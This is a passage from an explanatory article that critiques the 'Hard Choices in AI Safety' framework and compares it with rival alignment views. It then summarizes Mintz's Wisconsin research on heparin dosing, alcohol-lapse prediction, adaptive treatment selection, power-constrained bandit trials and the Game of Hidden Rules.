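Under optimization, the article reverses the standard meanings of verification and validation, a slip that engineers using it as a checklist should watch for. It describes verification as asking whether "the right system" was built, and validation as asking whether the system was "built right". In *Verification (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, verification shows that the system was built right, and NASA tells its engineers to keep asking, as part of validation, whether they are building the right product. The slip appears in the 2019 version, the 2021 preprint and the journal article. It doesn't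 affect the argument, since most of the surrounding questions are under the usual headings.

### Weak points

Dobbe and colleagues call the framework conceptual, and their article reports no trial in which a team used it. The article therefore gives no evidence that more deliberation produces safer systems, or that ordinary companies would accept the delay.

The article also has no rule for when to stop deliberating. Its closest guidance is that developers must first resolve any disagreement that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and can leave the rest to stakeholders. But the disagreement is often about what counts as success. In the step-goal example, the employer might call the app a success if insurance costs fell, while the wheelchair user would call it a failure from the start. The article adds that if dissent persists, not building the system should remain an option.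 That is a sensible safeguard, but not building also has drawbacks, especially in medicine, and the article doesn't say how much dissent would justify it.

The boldest claim is that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not just a means to it. This is hard to accept as it stands, because people can still approve a dangerous system after a fair and thorough discussion, and those the system injures will care more about the injury than about the discussion. The claim is more plausible where people disagree about what counts as harm.

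There is more evidence for the article's diagnosis than for its remedy. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers often fail to specify which values a system should follow or whose values they are. Dobbe has continued the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which responds to the International AI Safety Report from the perspective of system safety. Mintz has continued the argument mainly in talks for general audiences.

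### Rival views

The article most directly criticizes the approach of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, the center that funded Gilbert. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Russell's warning that with AI you get what you ask for, which may not be what you want. A machine that is certain of a badly chosen objective has no reason to stop pursuing it. Russell therefore proposes that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those are, and learn about them from human behavior. An unsure machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, because their objections are evidence about what they want.

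This is a strong case, and like "Hard Choices" it rejects an objective that engineers fix once and for all. The two differ over what to do when people have no settled preference or when their preferences conflict. Watching a city's residents won't reveal a shared view of police cameras if they don't have one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the preference-based approach dominant in theory and practice, and notes that the approach's supporters see a problem in combining many people's preferences.

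Mintz's health research is closer to Russell's method than the 2021 article might suggest, because the BAA also infers people's motives from their behavior. The article warns that such methods need detailed observation, which may violate people's privacy. Volunteers in a fitness study can consent to being observed, but the residents of a city with police cameras mostly can't.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) describe similar trouble with more recent training methods. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree about morals, none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. Their concern with legitimacy is similar to the one in "Hard Choices".

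Goodman, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a stricter conclusion from parity. Machine learning reduces every outcome to a single number, and one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. Options on a par don't fit this scheme, so Goodman argues that AI can't resolve hard choices and that people shouldn't delegate them to it. The main example is fairness, for which researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions. Some of the main ones generally can't be satisfied together. Goodman thinks some of these are on a par, so people have to commit to one before engineers can build it in. But a conflict between two definitions doesn't prove that they are on a par, since one may be better for a particular use. Goodman cites the 2019 version of "Hard Choices" as a related but different attempt. Goodman focuses mainly on which decisions should stay with people, while Dobbe and colleagues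 focus on how people should make them together.

Chang is less restrictive than Goodman. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects machines to keep making choices for people and wants designers to make machines recognize hard choices. In the February 2025 talk that Cheng describes, Chang said that a machine may be able to predict which option a person would commit to, but that the person still has to make the commitment, or the machine's values and the person's will diverge. Chang now has a British public grant to develop this into a "Parity Model" for AI, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law.

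The proposal is more specific than the HCAI framework, and engineers could test whether a machine recognizes the choices that people find hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that current designs can do this. Wang argues that agents built to optimize several objectives at once can't identify options that lack a common measure, and that bringing in a human won't work in many settings. A step-goal app, for example, sets a goal for every user every day, and few people would keep using it if it regularly stopped to ask them what they value.

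## Research at Wisconsin since 2020

Since moving to Wisconsin, Mintz has kept the basic method of the BAA but applied it to problems riskier than setting step goals, such as dosing blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a hemorrhage. Much of his recent health research concerns addiction, which he studies with John Curtin, a psychologist at the university, and Eric Pulick, a doctoral student he advised. According to his page *About me*, Pulick spent five years at Bosch, partly on brake systems for autonomous vehicles, and expected to graduate in spring 2026.

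### Heparin in intensive care

Hospitals give heparin to prevent blood clots, for example during dialysis. About a third of patients get the wrong dose. Staff can't directly measure how much heparin is in the body, and patients clear it at different speeds. The body usually clears half of a dose in 60 to 90 minutes, but this can take as little as 30 minutes or as long as two and a half hours. Staff therefore test how long the blood takes to clot, and often aim for 1.5 to 2.5 times the patient's normal clotting time.

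Qinyang He and Mintz (2023), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing*, describe how a patient's heparin level x changes from one hour to the next, given a dose u:

x_{t+1} = α·x_t + u_{t+1} if x_t ≤ k/(1 − α)

x_{t+1} = x_t − k + u_{t+1} otherwise

The body removes a fixed share of the heparin each hour when levels are low, but only a fixed amount, k, when they are high. A second equation converts the heparin level into a clotting time, using a number, b, for how strongly the patient responds.

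The algorithm uses 10 or 20 combinations of α and b, and gives more weight to those that better fit the patient's test results so far. It then picks the doses with the lowest weighted average penalty, and repeats the process after each new test. Because early estimates can be badly wrong, it doesn't rely on the best-fitting combination alone, though that would be simpler.

The two researchers simulated ten-day treatments for 25 patients, whose parameters they estimated from real intensive-care records. The algorithm kept clotting times in range 87.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a hospital protocol that sets doses by weight. A crude rule that raised or lowered the dose by 200 units in response to tests, using the model's estimate of each patient's range, reached 68.0%. More than a third of the improvement over the hospital protocol therefore required no optimization.

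The algorithm reached 87.7% when the penalty applied to any distance from the middle of the range, but only 59.6% when it applied just to time outside the range, even though that was the outcome of interest. With the second penalty, the algorithm could leave patients near the edge of the range, where a small error pushed them out.

These simulated patients followed the algorithm's own equations, as in the earlier weight-loss simulation. The researchers also tested the model's predictions against real records, where it did better than five other machine learning methods and correctly predicted 65% of the time whether the next test would be below, within or above the range. But when the result was above the range, where bleeding is the main danger, the model predicted this only 13% of the time. In about 35% of those cases it predicted a result below the range, which could lead a dosing system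 to give more heparin. The researchers note that above-range results were rare and that many of the missed ones were close to the upper limit, but this doesn't justify predicting a result below the range.

### Predicting lapses

Only about 10% of Americans with a substance use disorder receive any treatment. Curtin's talk *Developing a 'Smart' Recovery* describes a system that would predict lapses and advise patients on how to prevent them. A lapse is any use by someone who is trying to abstain. It can be an early sign of relapse, and with some drugs a single lapse can be fatal.

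Pulick, Curtin and Mintz (2025) worked on the prediction part in *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling*. They used data from 148 people with alcohol use disorder who had stopped drinking one to eight weeks before. Every morning for up to three months, the participants answered questions on their phones about topics such as mood, stress and urges to drink. They drank on about 7.5% of days, and nearly 45% of them reported no drinking.

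The most common approach is to train one model on many people, according to the review *Personalizing ecological momentary intervention for substance use disorders through data-driven decision rules*. Pulick and his co-authors instead fit a separate state space model to each person. In its simplest form it has two equations:

x_{t+1} = b·x_t + d + w_t

y_t = a·x_t + c + v_t

Here x is a hidden state of mind, y is something the researchers can observe, such as an answer or a lapse, and w and v are random noise. The numbers a, b, c and d are specific to each person. If b is close to 1, a bad day affects the next several days, and if b is close to 0, its effect is gone by the next morning. A computer estimates the risk for the coming week by running the first equation forward. In another 2025 paper, on sensor signals and maintenance events, Mintz, Bharadwaj and Veeramani used a related type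 of model for machines. UW-Madison lists the paper on Mintz's profile.

If someone has never lapsed, the model that best fits their data predicts that they never will. To avoid this, the researchers started each model from values typical of other participants and gradually gave more weight to the person's own data.

They compared the personal models with two standard methods trained on the whole group. Each model's score was the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen lapse day than to a randomly chosen day without a lapse. The table gives the estimated probability that the personal models had the highest average score of the three, by the number of days of data available per person.

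| Prediction | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse the same day | 0.732 | 0.999 | 0.760 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Lapse within three days | <0.001 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Lapse within seven days | <0.001 | 0.997 | 0.913 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With a month or more of data, the personal models were very probably better, although the dip at 45 days is hard to explain. A value of 0.999 means they were almost certainly better, but the advantage could still be small. With 15 days of data, the group models were almost certainly better at predicting several days ahead, probably because errors in a poorly fitted personal model build up as it predicts further ahead. New patients can't wait a month for useful warnings, so a real service might have to start with a group model and switch to personal models later.

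This study is the strongest evidence among the Wisconsin health papers because it tests predictions against what real people did. But nobody received treatment based on the predictions, so the study can't show whether warnings prevent lapses. Participants could earn up to about $800, and half of them answered on at least 86% of mornings. Unpaid patients may answer less often. The participants all came from the Madison area and 87% were white, so the models may work differently in other populations.

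### Choosing a treatment

A prediction is useful only if the app can act on it. In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders*, Pulick and Mintz (2025) consider an app that suggests one task a day. The task might be easy, such as reading a reminder about handling cravings, or demanding, such as a long exercise. The demanding task does more good, but only if the patient completes it. One platform they have in mind is A-CHESS, a recovery app that Gustafson and colleagues tested in a randomized trial. Gustafson's center helped draw Mintz to Wisconsin.

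Their model has a state x that works like fatigue:

x_{t+1} = b·x_t + c_a·d_t

probability of completing task a = e^(−λ_a·x_t)

The value of d is 1 if the patient completed the task and 0 otherwise, c_a is how tiring the task is, and λ_a is how quickly the chance of completing it falls as fatigue rises. One of their simulated patients has b = 0.8, with c = 1 and λ = 1 for demanding tasks and λ = 0.4 for easy ones. If this patient starts fresh and completes a demanding task, x rises to 1. The next day the chance of completing another is 37%, compared with 67% for an easy task. After a day off, those chances recover to 45% and 73%.

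Pulick and Mintz found that it was often best to follow the obvious plan of suggesting demanding tasks when patients are fresh and easy ones when they are tired, but that small changes could make a different plan better. In one example, the obvious plan was best when c for the easy task was 0.3. At 0.2, it was best to suggest an easy task to patients who were either fresh or very tired, and a demanding one to those in between. At 0.1, it was best to suggest only easy tasks.

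The evidence comes from a simulation of two invented patients over as many as 720 days. The two proposed algorithms generally did better than random choice and a rule that suggested a demanding task whenever the patient had completed the previous one. But for one patient, one of the algorithms initially did worse than both random choice and the rule. The differences between the algorithms took about 200 days to fade, and a real patient might stop using the app before then.

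### Learning about one person and about everyone

A personalization algorithm that quickly settles on the best message for each person rarely tries the others, which leaves researchers with too little data to tell what works for people in general. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for micro-randomized trials, which repeatedly randomize each participant's treatment, sometimes many times a day. Two of the co-authors, Stephanie Carpenter and Matthew Buman of Arizona State University, had run such a trial with office workers.

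The paper starts with ROGUE-TS, a new version of the ROGUE bandit from Berkeley. For each message, ROGUE-TS draws a random value from those still plausible given the data, then sends the message with the highest draw. Like ROGUE-UCB, it experiments less as its estimates become more certain.

The power constraint then gives every action a minimum probability. (Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect.) If the algorithm would otherwise choose among three messages with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, a minimum of 10% changes these to 80%, 10% and 10%.

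Li and colleagues derive how high the minimum has to be. In a simplified form of their result, each participant should on average receive each action at least this many times:

(1 + A)/(1 − A) + 2σ²z²/(N·Δ²)

A is the share of a message's freshness that carries over to the next decision, σ² is the variance of the noise, N is the number of participants, and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The error rates researchers will accept determine z. The first term is there because nobody knows how fresh each message was at the start.

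For example, if A = 0.8, σ² = 4, Δ = 0.5 and z = 3.24 (the value for three actions at the paper's error rates), a trial with 15 people needs about 31 tries of each action per person, or 15% of 210 decisions. A trial with 60 people needs about 15, or 7%. A larger trial can therefore experiment less on each participant, but in this example it always needs at least nine tries of each action per person.

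The researchers tested the method in simulations fitted to the office trial, in which workers received a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no message every half hour. The ROGUE algorithms reached the goal of 80% power only with the minimum, and they still chose better messages than pure chance. Li and colleagues also report that ROGUE-TS produced almost a minute more standing per half hour than the next best algorithm, but elsewhere they describe it as still catching up with the older ROGUE-UCB, so its advantage over that version is doubtful.

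Because of the minimum, some participants will get a message that the algorithm predicts will be worse for them, mainly for the benefit of future users. This hardly matters for a reminder to stand up, but it could matter in bipolar disorder, the subject of the paper's other data set. Li and colleagues suggest experimenting less where a treatment could do harm, and under the HCAI framework the participants would help decide how much less.

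### Fairness and explanations

Two earlier papers are about making models fairer and easier to understand. Mintz began *Flexible Regularization Approaches for Fairness in Deep Learning*, written with Olfat, before he moved to Wisconsin. It appeared at a control engineering conference in 2020, according to CSAuthors. Regularization adds a penalty to the quantity that a model minimizes in training. For fairness, a basic version is:

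prediction error + λ · (difference in outcomes between groups)

A larger λ means giving up more accuracy for more equal outcomes. Somebody has to choose λ and decide which difference to penalize, and "Hard Choices" argues that engineers shouldn't make such decisions alone.

*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2022) is by Li, Cummings and Mintz, who also wrote the 2020 paper on Parkinson's disease. A local explainer is a simple model that approximates a complicated one for a few similar cases, such as patients of about the same age with the same symptoms. Aggregation combines several explainers to cover more patients. But an explanation simple enough for a doctor to use tends to become less accurate as it covers more patients.

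### The Game of Hidden Rules

Mintz has also helped compare how people and machines learn. In the Game of Hidden Rules, a player clears a six-by-six board by moving pieces into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which piece, and the player finds out only whether each move worked.

For *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) recruited about 25 people online for each rule, and each person played three to seven rounds. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE, started from scratch and played 4,000 and 60,000 rounds. A journal version appeared in *IEEE Access* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2024).

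The four basic rules were about equally hard for people, but some were much harder than others for the algorithms, and the hardest was a rule that sorted pieces by shape. The researchers think the input format made this rule difficult, because it didn't indicate that a star in one square and a star in another were the same shape.

They then loosened the rules. One basic rule required using the buckets in clockwise order, and a looser version accepted any bucket on every second move. Both algorithms found all six looser rules easier. People found three of them harder (p = 0.014 or less), all involving a sequence, and showed no significant difference on the others. Pulick and colleagues suggest that people learn by ruling out wrong ideas, and a move that always works doesn't rule anything out. If so, making a task more forgiving could help a machine but confuse the person working with it.

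The study doesn't show whether people or algorithms learn faster, because it measured people by their first run of ten correct moves and algorithms by their total mistakes. People also knew what "clockwise" means before they played. Both algorithms were old by 2023, so the results may not apply to current AI systems.

Newer work with the game comes from Rutgers University. In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an agent that uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They compare two ways of describing the board to the agent, by features and by objects, a comparison directly relevant to the earlier trouble with shapes. In *Objective Metrics for AI Assurance*, Gallos (2026) presents a broader plan to use the game to measure human and artificial intelligence side by side and find out how to combine them. Paul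 Kantor and Vladimir Menkov, two of Mintz's co-authors on the 2023 study, are involved in both projects, but neither project names Mintz.
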